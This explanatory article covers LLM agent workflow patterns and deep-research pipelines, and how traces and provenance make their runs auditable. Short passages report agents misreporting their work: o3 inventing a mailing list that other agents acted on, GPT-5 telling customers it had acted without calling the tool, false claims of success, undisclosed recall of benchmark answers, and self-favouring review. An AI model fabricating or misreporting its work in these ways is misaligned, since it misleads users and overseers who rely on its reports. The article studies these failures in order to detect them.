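# Reusable workflow patterns for LLM agents and how to make them inspectable

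## What agents and workflows are, and what it means to inspect one

A workflow pattern for LLM agents is a reusable way of arranging calls to a large language model (LLM) to complete a task too long or varied for a single call. Developers use these patterns to process refund requests, change code across many files, and write research briefs with citations. A run of a workflow is inspectable if someone who did not watch it can find out afterwards what the workflow did and what its output was based on.

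A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot search the web or change a database by itself. To make that possible, a developer gives the model descriptions of tools and the inputs each one takes. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This exchange is a tool call. Because requests and results both pass through the harness, it can record them independently of what the model later writes about its own work.

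A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, and long tasks produce more text than fits in it. One remedy is to replace older text with a summary, or to have the model save notes in a memory file that later calls read. Another is to give parts of the task to subagents, which are model instances with their own context windows. The orchestrator is the agent or script that divides the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. Both remedies lose information. If a subagent reads twenty web pages and returns one paragraph, the orchestrator works only from that paragraph.

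An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop and chooses each step as it goes, instead of following a sequence written in advance. For example, an agent asked when a drug was approved in Japan might run a search, open a page, find that the page covers only Europe, and search again in different words. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or the software running the loop reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

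### Fixed paths and chosen paths

A developer could also put the path in code, which would make the system a workflow. For example, one model call writes a search query, the code runs the search, and a second call drafts an answer from the first five results. Then a gate, which is a check that must pass before the next step starts, checks whether the draft contains a date. The steps run in this order for every question, even when all five results are about Europe.

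In Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish workflows from agents. In a workflow, predefined code paths direct the models and tools, while an agent's model directs its own process and tool use. They recommend workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. They warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. For many applications they recommend neither, since a single model call with retrieved text and a few examples is usually enough.

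The two definitions describe the ends of a scale. In one arrangement that Schluntz and Zhang classify as a workflow, a central model decides how to split each task and delegates the parts. Code fixes only the sequence of dividing the task, delegating the parts and assembling the results. Conversely, a harness that stops an agent after ten steps and asks a person before every payment leaves the model fewer decisions. An agent can also run inside one step of a workflow. It is therefore more useful to ask whether code or a model makes each decision in a system than to ask whether the whole system is an agent.

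Systems in commercial use sat towards the fixed end in 2025. Between April and November that year, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Of the surveyed systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues conclude that the teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep control and reliability. Many respondents came through the researchers' own networks and events, and the 68% figure may well have changed since.

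Where a system falls on the scale from workflow to agent determines how much an inspector can learn before a run and how much only afterwards. They can read a workflow's code in advance and list the steps it allows. An agent may take a different path each time it attempts the same task, so only a record of a run shows which path it took.

### Three questions about a run

That record, the trace, is the sequence of inputs, model calls, tool calls, results and outputs of one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide to testing agents, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end its trace by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

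A trace lists events in order. Provenance is the set of recorded relations that show what went into an output and which steps produced it. Order alone does not establish these relations, because an agent may open a page and then write a sentence that uses nothing from it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing and provenance and argues for separating three questions: what happened, what influenced the result, and what evidence supports it.

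Each question needs its own method. Suppose a harness passes ten passages to a model and the model writes one sentence. An inspector can learn what happened by reading the log, which records the passages and the sentence. To learn what influenced the sentence, the inspector has to remove a passage, rerun the step and see whether the sentence changes, preferably several times, since the output varies between runs anyway. To learn what supports the sentence, the inspector judges whether a passage, if true, warrants it, which requires no knowledge of the run. The third passage may have influenced the sentence even though only the eighth, which had no influence, supports it.

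The answers differed completely in the AI Village, an experiment in which several agents, each with its own computer, pursue a shared goal and talk in a group chat. In spring 2025 the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. *Season 2 Recap*, published by AI Digest, which runs the experiment, reports that OpenAI's model o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with a fitting name. All four agents then searched for the list for four days, while several people repeatedly told them that it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually "rebuilt" it from its own mailbox, and the result listed the agents and the help desk.

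Four days of searching ended with one empty file. As far as anyone can tell, a false note influenced the agents. According to the recap, the other agents were prone to taking o3's inventions at face value and writing them into their memories. Nobody re-ran the four days without the note, but it is hard to see what else would have sent four agents after a list of exactly 93 people. There was no evidence that the list existed. An inspector who mistook influence for support would see several agents acting consistently on a shared belief and might conclude that the list was real, while one who looked only for support would discard the note as worthless and miss what led to the four-day search.

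Summaries make such notes harder to catch. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how an agent that notices a mismatch within a session can check its action log. But after enough rounds of summary, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent takes it as given.

### Who wrote the record

Anyone inspecting a run after it ends has only its records to go on, and some records are more reliable than others. Wang and colleagues sort them by origin. Instrumented records come from the harness and show, for example, that a model received ten particular passages or that a tool returned an error. Declared records are the model's statements about its work, such as a citation or a remark that it has checked three sources. Inferred records are judgements that a person or another model makes afterwards, such as that a passage supports a sentence or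 that the fourth step caused the failure.

A single line of a log can combine two of these. When o3 announced its mailing list, the chat system's record that o3 sent the message was instrumented, but the list's existence was only declared. A dependable log can still contain false statements. The explanation of what happened is inferred. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reproduces a message in which one of the organisers told the agents that the lost sign-ups they remembered were not real. He thought one agent had hallucinated the sign-ups and all the agents had then recorded them. The same page includes a day-by-day account written afterwards by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. That account gives attendance at the final event as about 25, while the recap gives 23.

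A record's origin also limits which of the three questions it can answer. Instrumented records establish what happened. They rarely establish influence, which takes a re-run or a similar test, except when the harness itself starts a step in response to an event, such as an automatic retry after an error. They never establish support, however detailed the logging, because support is a relation between two pieces of content that someone has to read and compare. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers who want an auditable agent to log at the level of steps and spend the rest of the budget on a way to re-run steps and a fixed procedure for judging evidence.

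Declared records are the weakest of the three, and the easiest to mistake for stronger evidence, because they often read like first-hand accounts. A model can cite a passage it did not use, or act on a memory note without mentioning it. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is also model output, and it may not reflect the computation that led to the answer.

Unreliable declarations can also mislead those who rely on them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines false success, where an agent says it has completed a task but has failed. Confident wording systematically misled models judging such runs, whatever the actual outcome. A verdict of "task completed" from such a judge may do little more than repeat the agent's own claim, and a reader who does not know where the verdict came from has no way to discount it.

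### Right answers from unsound runs

Inspecting a run is useful even when the final answer is correct, because very different runs can produce the same answer. Interpretability researchers, for example, have begun to use agents to work out which parts of a neural network do a given job, and to grade the agents against published findings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that Claude could list the exact components of one such finding from memory, and that it did not mention recognising the case during its analysis. A match with the literature could therefore come from investigation or from recall, and the agent's explanation would read the same either way.

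Rechecking an answer does not always show whether the system reached it by the intended means. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes 11 problems on a web-research test that the system solved by unintended means. On a re-run without the leaked material, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct.

The most detailed measurements come from customer service. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline or retail requests from a simulated customer under a written policy. Each model attempted each task four times. The benchmark awards a success mainly for reaching the right end state. Cao and colleagues then applied six further checks, each scored 0 or 1, and multiplied the scores, so that one failed check cancels the success. Four of the checks concern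 integrity:

- whether the agent's actions obeyed the policy
- whether its statements about the policy were accurate
- whether it had done what it told the customer it had done
- whether the data it reported matched what its tools returned

The other two ask whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the domain, failed at least one check. Excluding these lowered Mistral-Large-3's success rate in retail from 0.68 to 0.16 and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 0.61 to 0.27, which reversed their order. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would carry out an action they had confirmed, but then didn't issue the tool call. Only comparing the declared record with the instrumented one reveals this fault.

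These verdicts are themselves inferred records, and GPT-5 was the judge, including of its own runs. It had the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript, which is more than many judges get. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. They checked only cases the judge had flagged, so this figure doesn't measure how many violations it missed. The six checks weigh every violation equally, so the share of unsound successes doesn't measure how much harm they would have done.

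The benchmark's marks were sometimes wrong too. Some runs passed only because the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could carry out an action. The successor test, τ²-bench, marked Claude Opus 4.5 as failing a flight-booking problem after it found a loophole in the policy and, by Anthropic's account, came up with a better solution for the customer than the expected one.

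## The common workflow patterns and what each leaves to check

Splitting a task into several model calls produces intermediate outputs, such as an outline, a category label, a worker's notes or a reviewer's verdict, that an inspector can check before the final answer. Anthropic's 2024 guide describes five patterns: prompt chaining, routing, parallelization, orchestrator-workers and evaluator-optimizer. They differ in which intermediate outputs they produce and in what an inspector will still miss.

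### Chains and routes

Prompt chaining runs a fixed sequence of model calls, each working on the output of the one before. For example, one call writes an outline, a gate checks the outline against some criteria, and a second call writes the document. A program can check the outline for required headings, and a person can read it in a minute, but the outline doesn't show why the model left a topic out. To find out whether the second call followed the outline, someone has to compare the document with it.

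Long chains need gates because errors accumulate. Suppose each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, and one failed step spoils the result. The whole chain then succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Now suppose a gate follows each step. It catches 80% of errors, never rejects good work, and sends a caught error back for one retry, which also succeeds 95% of the time. Each step now succeeds with probability 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988, and the whole chain with probability 0.988¹⁰, or about 89%.

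The assumption about retries is optimistic, since the same model may well repeat its error on the same input. If only half of the retries succeed, the chain's success rate drops to 74%. In the 89% case, 1.2% of steps still go wrong. Most of these errors (1 percentage point) are hard to find because they passed the gate the first time and the log records them as passes. To check whether a gate catches 80% of errors, a developer has to test it on outputs with known errors, because the log of a live run identifies only the errors the gate caught.

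In routing, a classifier, which can be a model or a conventional program, reads the input and picks one of several follow-up procedures. Refund requests might go to one prompt and technical questions to another, or easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. The intermediate product is a label, which is easy to audit because a person can relabel a sample of requests and count the disagreements. However, the log shows only the route taken, so if the router sends a hard question to the cheap model, nobody sees what the expensive model would have answered unless the developer runs some requests through both. An input that fits none of the categories may still get a label, and then it looks like any other input in the log.

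### Parallel workers and votes

Parallelization means running several LLM calls at once and combining their results in code. In the form Anthropic names sectioning, each call, or worker, does a different part of a task. One worker might review a program's login code while another reviews its payment code. The developer fixes the division in advance, and because the reports stay separate, an inspector can trace a mistake to one worker. Faults that involve more than one section are harder to find, because neither worker will report a vulnerability that arises only when login and payment interact. The merging step can also drop a finding or blend two contradictory ones, so Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) advises developers to decide how to combine results before building the workers.

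In voting, all the calls attempt the same task, and code takes the most common answer. If three voters each err independently 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong when exactly two err (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%) or all three do (0.2³ = 0.8%). The total is 10.4%, roughly half the error rate of a single voter. The log also contains the individual votes, so an inspector can start with the questions where the votes differed.

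The calculation assumes that the voters err independently, but copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions because they share their training and read the same prompt. If the three voters gave the same answer on half of all questions and erred independently on the rest, the majority would be wrong 15.2% of the time. If they always gave the same answer, it would be wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single voter.

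*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, expresses this loss as an effective number of voters, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two. With ρ at 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 votes, and the formula implies that even a thousand would count as only 3.3. The paper concludes that giving each voter a different solution strategy does not remedy the loss.

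Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had each model answer every problem eight times and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, this probability was 0.75 for the smaller and 0.77 for the larger of two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on. It would be 0.11 if wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine wrong options. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with open-ended answers, it was 0.26 and 0.19. Voting should therefore filter out errors better when wrong answers can vary more. Turning on the reasoning mode raised the probability in all ten comparisons, but it also reduced the number of problems that the model mostly got wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall benefit of voting.

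On some questions, adding votes lowers accuracy. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that if a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, the accuracy of the vote falls towards zero as samples are added, even as the chance that at least one sample is right rises towards one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two signals that take little compute, the level of agreement among a few samples and the model's uncertainty about each word, and found that neither could identify such problems in advance on hard science questions. A unanimous vote is therefore weak grounds for leaving an answer unchecked, though a split vote is still a reason to look closer.

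Mixing different models helps less than one might hope because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. This comparison somewhat favors the single model, since a developer may not know beforehand which one will be best. But at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, and the vote did not always select it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Better models may not solve the problem, since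 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

Voters that read each other's answers are even less independent. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) had five copies of a small Llama model debate MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds. All five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. An inspector who finds a unanimous vote in a log should therefore check whether the voters saw each other's answers before voting.

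### Orchestrators and reviewers

The orchestrator-workers pattern resembles sectioning, except that a model decides how to divide the task. It suits jobs whose parts nobody can list in advance, such as a code change that may affect an unknown number of files. An inspector can compare the orchestrator's written assignments with the user's request to check, for example, that an instruction not to change the public interface reached every worker. A subtask that the orchestrator overlooked has no entry, so the inspector can notice the omission only by working out independently what the task required. Anything a worker left out of its report may appear only in that worker's trace.

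In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one LLM call writes a draft, a second call reviews it against stated criteria, and the first revises it. This repeats until the reviewer accepts the draft or code stops the loop at a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic recommends the pattern where the criteria are clear and measurable, but advises using a deterministic tool where one exists, such as a linter for code style. If the harness keeps every draft and critique, an inspector can see whether each revision dealt with the objection. Acceptance covers only the criteria in the reviewer's instructions, so a translation that reads well but reverses the meaning of a sentence could pass a review for tone.

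Discussion and revision can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined a run of ChatEval, a workflow in which agents with different roles respond to each other, on grade-school mathematics problems. Between the first agent's answer and the final output, 36 of 371 answers went from right to wrong and 6 went from wrong to right. In one case the agents' messages still contained the right answer, but the final output did not. This was a single run, but it is a good reason to keep first drafts, since a program can compare them with the final output and flag every answer that changed.

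In June 2026, Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) described a feature of its coding tool, Claude Code, in which the model writes a script for the task at hand and the script then starts and coordinates subagents. Two of the patterns it lists are old ones renamed: classify-and-act is routing, and fan-out-and-synthesize is sectioning followed by a merge. Four others recombine parts of the original five:

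- **Adversarial verification** hands each subagent's output to a separate subagent that looks for faults in it. This is the reviewer from evaluator-optimizer, without a built-in revision.
- **Generate-and-filter** produces many ideas, removes duplicates and keeps those that pass a review. It joins parallel generation to an evaluator.
- **Tournament** has several agents attempt the same task in different ways, and a judging agent compares the results in pairs until one is left. It is a variant of voting in which a judge replaces the count.
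- **Loop until done** keeps starting agents until some condition holds, such as a round that turns up nothing new. It borrows the loop from evaluator-optimizer but sets no fixed number of rounds.

The best entry in a tournament has to win every round, so the chance that a judging error eliminates it grows with the number of rounds. With 16 entries, it has to win four comparisons. If the judge picks the better of two entries 80% of the time, the best entry wins the tournament with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Every verdict is in the log, so a person can re-judge a few to estimate how often the judge is right.

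The loop-until-done pattern can stop too early because it ends after one round that finds nothing. If one bug remains in a program and each round has an even chance of finding it, the loop will end with the bug still there half the time. Requiring two empty rounds in a row would cut this to a quarter if the rounds were independent, which is again doubtful for copies of one model.

Anthropic says three failures become more likely the longer Claude works in a single context window, and it offers these patterns as remedies. First, Claude may stop early, for instance by declaring a security review finished after 35 of its 50 items. A script that starts one subagent per item and counts the results will reveal any missing items, though a subagent may still do its item carelessly. Second, Claude may drift from the goal as repeated summaries drop special cases and prohibitions. Subagents with short,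 narrow tasks have less history to lose. Third, Claude tends to favour its own findings when asked to verify them. Anthropic gives examples of these failures but does not report how often they occur.

### When a model reviews its own work

Researchers have measured this last tendency, called self-preference, by asking models to judge their own answers alongside those of other models. On ArenaHard, one of two datasets in *UDA* (2025), one model rated its own answers 38% lower than other judges did, while another rated its own 90% higher. *UDA* notes that large models tend to favour their own answers even when the answers carry no names. Giving the reviewer a fresh context window, as Anthropic suggests, removes the history of the writer's work, but it probably does not remove a preference that appears even without names.

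*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model acting as a judge may prefer its own text simply because that text is better. A test for self-preference bias therefore needs a measure of quality that does not come from the judge.

Using a different model as the reviewer should reduce self-preference, but the two models may still make the same mistakes, for the same reason that voters do. Other biases would also remain. Research surveyed in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that model judges also respond to the order, length and sentiment of the answers. The effect of order is easy to test by swapping the two answers and running the judge again. A verdict that changes should not be trusted. Errors of substance are better checked by means outside both models, such as running the code or reading the cited source.

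### One agent against several

Extra agents give an inspector more to read, and whether they improve results depends heavily on which factors, such as computation, a comparison controls for. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* reports that multi-agent systems outperformed single agents by 90.2% in internal research on tasks with several independent lines of inquiry, but such systems usually use far more computation. A single agent given the same amount might have narrowed the gap.

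*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for using a single agent. A single agent reads the full context, while the agents in a multi-agent system pass one another messages written from that context. By the data processing inequality, those messages cannot contain more information about the right answer than the context does. A perfect reader of the full context would therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader of the messages.

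They then tested single agents and several multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts. Every system had the same budget of thinking tokens, the word fragments a model generates while it reasons. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too small for either kind of system to reason usefully.

Real models use context imperfectly, especially when it is long or noisy, and Tran and Kiela expect multi-agent designs to catch up with single agents in those cases. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this as a trade-off between what one agent loses as its context grows and what a multi-agent system loses at each handoff. In the simplest case, splitting the work is better beyond a certain task length, but only if the single agent's loss eventually exceeds the loss from one handoff. That length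 should increase if models keep getting better at using long contexts.

The kind of task matters a great deal. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations with the same tools and a matched limit on total steps. On average the multi-agent designs did 0.3% worse, but the average conceals enormous differences:

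| Task | Single agent | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | at least 57% above the single agent, in relative terms |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

In the financial task, separate agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before, and the agents used much of their budget on messages about unnecessary subtasks. Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused. Measured by the share of tasks failed, the amplification was only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold.

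From the same data, Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on τ²-bench's customer-service conversations, comparing one agent with a team made up of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent and a policy advisor. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that met the paper's mechanical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis it trailed by 28 percentage points on average. It also did worse, by 13 and 22 points, in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain.

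Yang and Shi disclose a flaw in the team. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions, which only the database agent had, and the database agent exactly followed only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders to change data. The result is therefore weak evidence against orchestrators in general, but it shows how a handoff can fail. The harness detected these failures by logging each order and comparing it with the tool call that followed.

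Fu and colleagues compared six multi-agent workflows with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 throughout. EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts, scored 79.7% against the single agent's 76.7% and used 27% more tokens. The other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points lower than the single agent. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. It scored 22 points higher on a test of following instructions, but 4% on AIME, where the single agent scored 49%. Jarvis, which plans a task and hands the parts to executors, scored 46.7% on GAIA, a test that involves web research and reading files. The single agent scored 37.6% and used more tokens, although each system had only one run.

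Many apparent gains from multi-agent systems disappear against a fair baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies, including those by Tran and Kiela and by Kim and colleagues. Of 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system had beaten a single pass by one model, 53 no longer showed a gain when the baseline was several independent samples. The multi-agent system did no better than the baseline in 74% of all 474 comparisons that used a sampled or resource-matched baseline. Six of the nine studies were already sceptical audits, so these figures don't estimate how often multi-agent designs fail in general.

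The strongest recent result in favour of teams comes from tasks where a program can score every attempt, such as speeding up code or completing a formal proof. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of organising 100 agents on 12 such tasks. Ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes in a forum, beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried that arrangement.

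Their explanation is statistical. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts scores roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). The second term grows slowly with N, so making a tenth as many attempts lowers the best score only a little. With 200 agents and equal spread, teams of ten have to raise the mean by only 0.88σ to match the best score from 200 independent agents. A single large team gets no benefit from the second term, because it makes only one attempt. Coordination did not always help. When the researchers replaced the forum with an orchestrator that assigned all the work, the teams did worse than independent agents on all three tasks they report.

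Most of these comparisons used models weaker than the current best, so the exact percentages will not carry over. The advice in Anthropic's guide to try a single agent first and keep its score as a baseline still seems right. Multiple agents look most promising where the parts of a task are independent or where a program can score the results. A developer may still want a separate reviewer or a fixed chain because it makes the run easier to inspect, but should weigh any lost accuracy against that benefit.

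### The patterns side by side

| Pattern | Checkable product | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Each step's output and gate verdict | Errors that passed the gate |
| Routing | The label | What another route would have produced |
| Sectioning | Each worker's result | Faults between sections, losses in merging |
| Voting | Individual votes | Errors the voters share |
| Orchestrator-workers | Assignments and reports | Overlooked subtasks, material left out of reports |
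| Evaluator-optimizer | Drafts and critiques | Faults outside the criteria |
| Adversarial verification | Objections to each output | Mistakes that author and verifier share |
| Generate-and-filter | Kept and rejected ideas | Ideas no agent produced |
| Tournament | Verdict on each pair | How entries that never met compare |
| Loop until done | Findings per round, stop condition | Items every round missed |

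## A research-brief pipeline, step by step

A research brief answers a question using sources, which it cites. Developers usually call systems that write these briefs deep research systems. They combine several of the patterns above. A chain sets the order of the stages, parallel workers search, and in some designs reviewers vote on what the workers found. Most designs include the stages below, though one agent may handle several stages, and some systems search again after reading.

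| Stage | Input | Output | Worth keeping | Usual fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the question | The user's request | A question with a scope and a date | Both wordings | The brief answers a different question |
| Plan | The fixed question | Assignments for searchers | The plan and every change to it | Gaps and overlaps |
| Search | Assignments | A list of pages | Queries and all results, opened or not | Weak sources crowd out good ones |
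| Read and extract | Pages | Claims with supporting passages | The exact passages and copies of the pages | A claim goes further than its passage |
| Cross-check | Claims with passages | Accepted, rejected and unchecked claims | Rejected and unchecked claims, with reasons | Reviewers share the reader's mistake |
| Write | Accepted claims | A draft | The draft and the notes behind it | New detail appears or a condition disappears |
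| Attach citations | The draft and the sources | The cited brief | The passage behind each statement | The link leads to a real page that does not support the statement |

An error in the finished brief may have come from any of these stages. An inspector can check the stages one at a time using the products in the fourth column.

### Four designs

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Research, a feature of the Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the work, saves the plan to memory and starts subagents, typically three to five, which search in parallel and report back. The lead agent then decides whether to start more subagents. Once it has enough information, it writes the report, and a separate citation agent reads the report and the documents to work out where each citation belongs.

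This system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, achieved the 90.2% gain mentioned earlier over Opus 4 alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided the companies among its subagents and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Anthropic found that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents about 4 times as many. If that ratio held in the test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work.

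Claude Code's `/deep-research` command gives the model less freedom. *Trying Dynamic Workflow in Claude Code*, a developer's blog post, includes an early version of the command's script.

One agent splits the question into five search angles, and five others each run one search. A separate reader then extracts claims from each page, three verifiers vote on each claim, and a final agent writes the report. A script runs these stages in a fixed order and never returns to an earlier one.

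The other two designs are open source: AI-Q, from the chip maker NVIDIA, and MS-Agent, from the model-sharing platform ModelScope. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced how information moves through both. The four systems divide the work as follows:

| Task | Research | `/deep-research` | AI-Q, as Hirsch and colleagues studied it | MS-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
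| Plan | Lead agent | Scoping agent | Planner, which also searches | Orchestrator, before any search |
| Search and read | Subagents | Searchers, then one reader per page | Researchers, using a search service's extracts and summaries | A small model summarises pages; researchers write notes |
| Write | Lead agent | Final agent | Orchestrator | Reporter, chapter by chapter; orchestrator edits |
| Attach citations | Citation agent | Final agent | Orchestrator | Reporter and orchestrator |

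AI-Q and MS-Agent both used weaker models for reading than for final editing. In the versions Hirsch and colleagues ran, AI-Q used GPT-5.2 as orchestrator and a small NVIDIA model as researcher, while MS-Agent's models ranged from GPT-5 nano for page summaries to GPT-5 for the orchestrator. This saves money because reading uses many tokens, but the stronger model cannot restore a condition that the weaker one left out of its notes.

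### Fixing the question and planning

The instructions in the `/deep-research` script tell Claude to ask two or three clarifying questions and then pass on a refined question. Their example is "what car to buy", which has no useful answer without a budget and a country. Every searcher and verifier receives the refined question. If it misstates what the user wanted, they will all work on the wrong question, and their agreement won't show that they answered the right one. The script never receives the original request, so an inspector also needs the conversation to compare the two.

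AI-Q makes this stage more formal. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a model call that decides whether a request needs a direct reply, a quick search or deep research. Before deep research starts, another agent drafts a plan for the user to approve. A failed quick search can also lead to this planning step. However, the code detects failure only from an empty answer or phrases such as "unable to find" near the end of the reply, so a confident wrong answer goes to the user unchanged.

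The plan then divides the question into assignments. Anthropic's lead agent at first wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The lead agent now must give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. Someone reading these assignments side by side can often spot an overlap before any search runs.

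Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so Anthropic added ranges to the prompts: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than 10 subagents for complex research. An inspector can compare these ranges with the calls in the trace. The lead agent saves its plan to memory because the system cuts older text once the context exceeds 200,000 tokens, and the plan would otherwise be among the first text lost.

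A planner can work with or without search results. MS-Agent's orchestrator plans from the model's existing knowledge, so its plan may leave out a recent event. AI-Q's planner avoids this by searching while it drafts the outline, but it may build the outline around whatever the first results cover.

### Searching

Agents tend to write long, specific queries that return few results, so Anthropic tells its agents to start with short, broad ones and narrow down. Agents also choose poor sources. Testers of early versions of Research noticed that it chose content farms (sites that mass-produce articles to rank well in search engines) over academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped. To diagnose this fault, an inspector needs the complete list of search results, because a list of the pages an agent opened doesn't show whether it passed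 over a better source or never saw one.

A pipeline should also record failed searches. Ruhe (2026) describes four agents that plan, write queries, search and report, passing structured data to one another. If some searches fail, the pipeline continues with the results it has. That is sensible for a job with dozens of searches, but the report should list the ones that failed. Otherwise, a reader may assume there is no evidence on a topic when the search for it failed.

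Designs differ most in whether the first results can change what the system searches for next. In *An autopsy of Claude Code's deep research*, Balić notes that `/deep-research` writes all its queries at the start. He asked it whether LoRA, which adapts a model by training a small set of added weights, matches full fine-tuning for open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The report included a caveat that its evidence at 70 billion was thin, but the script had no way to run another search in response.

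Most comparable products do search again. Anthropic's lead agent can send out new subagents, and the earlier version of AI-Q runs two rounds by default. Balić quotes similar descriptions from other companies: OpenAI's Deep Research changes course as it reads, Google's Gemini repeats a cycle of searching and reading, and Perplexity refines its plan as it finds more information.

A single round is still faster, because no search waits for an earlier result, and an inspector can check all five queries against the question in a minute. It can also work well on puzzles. Balić asked for a five-kilometre race at a former California theme park with "bubble gum" in its title. Four of the five searches independently found that the name was Bubba Gump, a restaurant brand, and the report corrected the question instead of forcing an answer.

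### Reading and extracting

The reader turns a page into claims that someone can check. Each reader in `/deep-research` returns up to five claims from its page, each with a direct quotation and a grade for importance. The reader also grades the page, from primary source down to unreliable. The quotation is the most valuable part because it lets a person check a claim in seconds without reading the page.

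It is still a declared record, however. The script requires the reader to supply a quotation, but no step checks that the quotation appears on the page. The three verifiers judge the claim against the same quotation, so if the reader invents a convincing one, all three may accept the claim. A program could catch invented quotations with a quick search of the saved page for the quoted words.

MS-Agent's page summariser receives at most the first 50,000 characters of a page, so anything later in a long report or law is lost without an error message. An inspector can detect this only if the harness records how much of each page it passed to the summariser.

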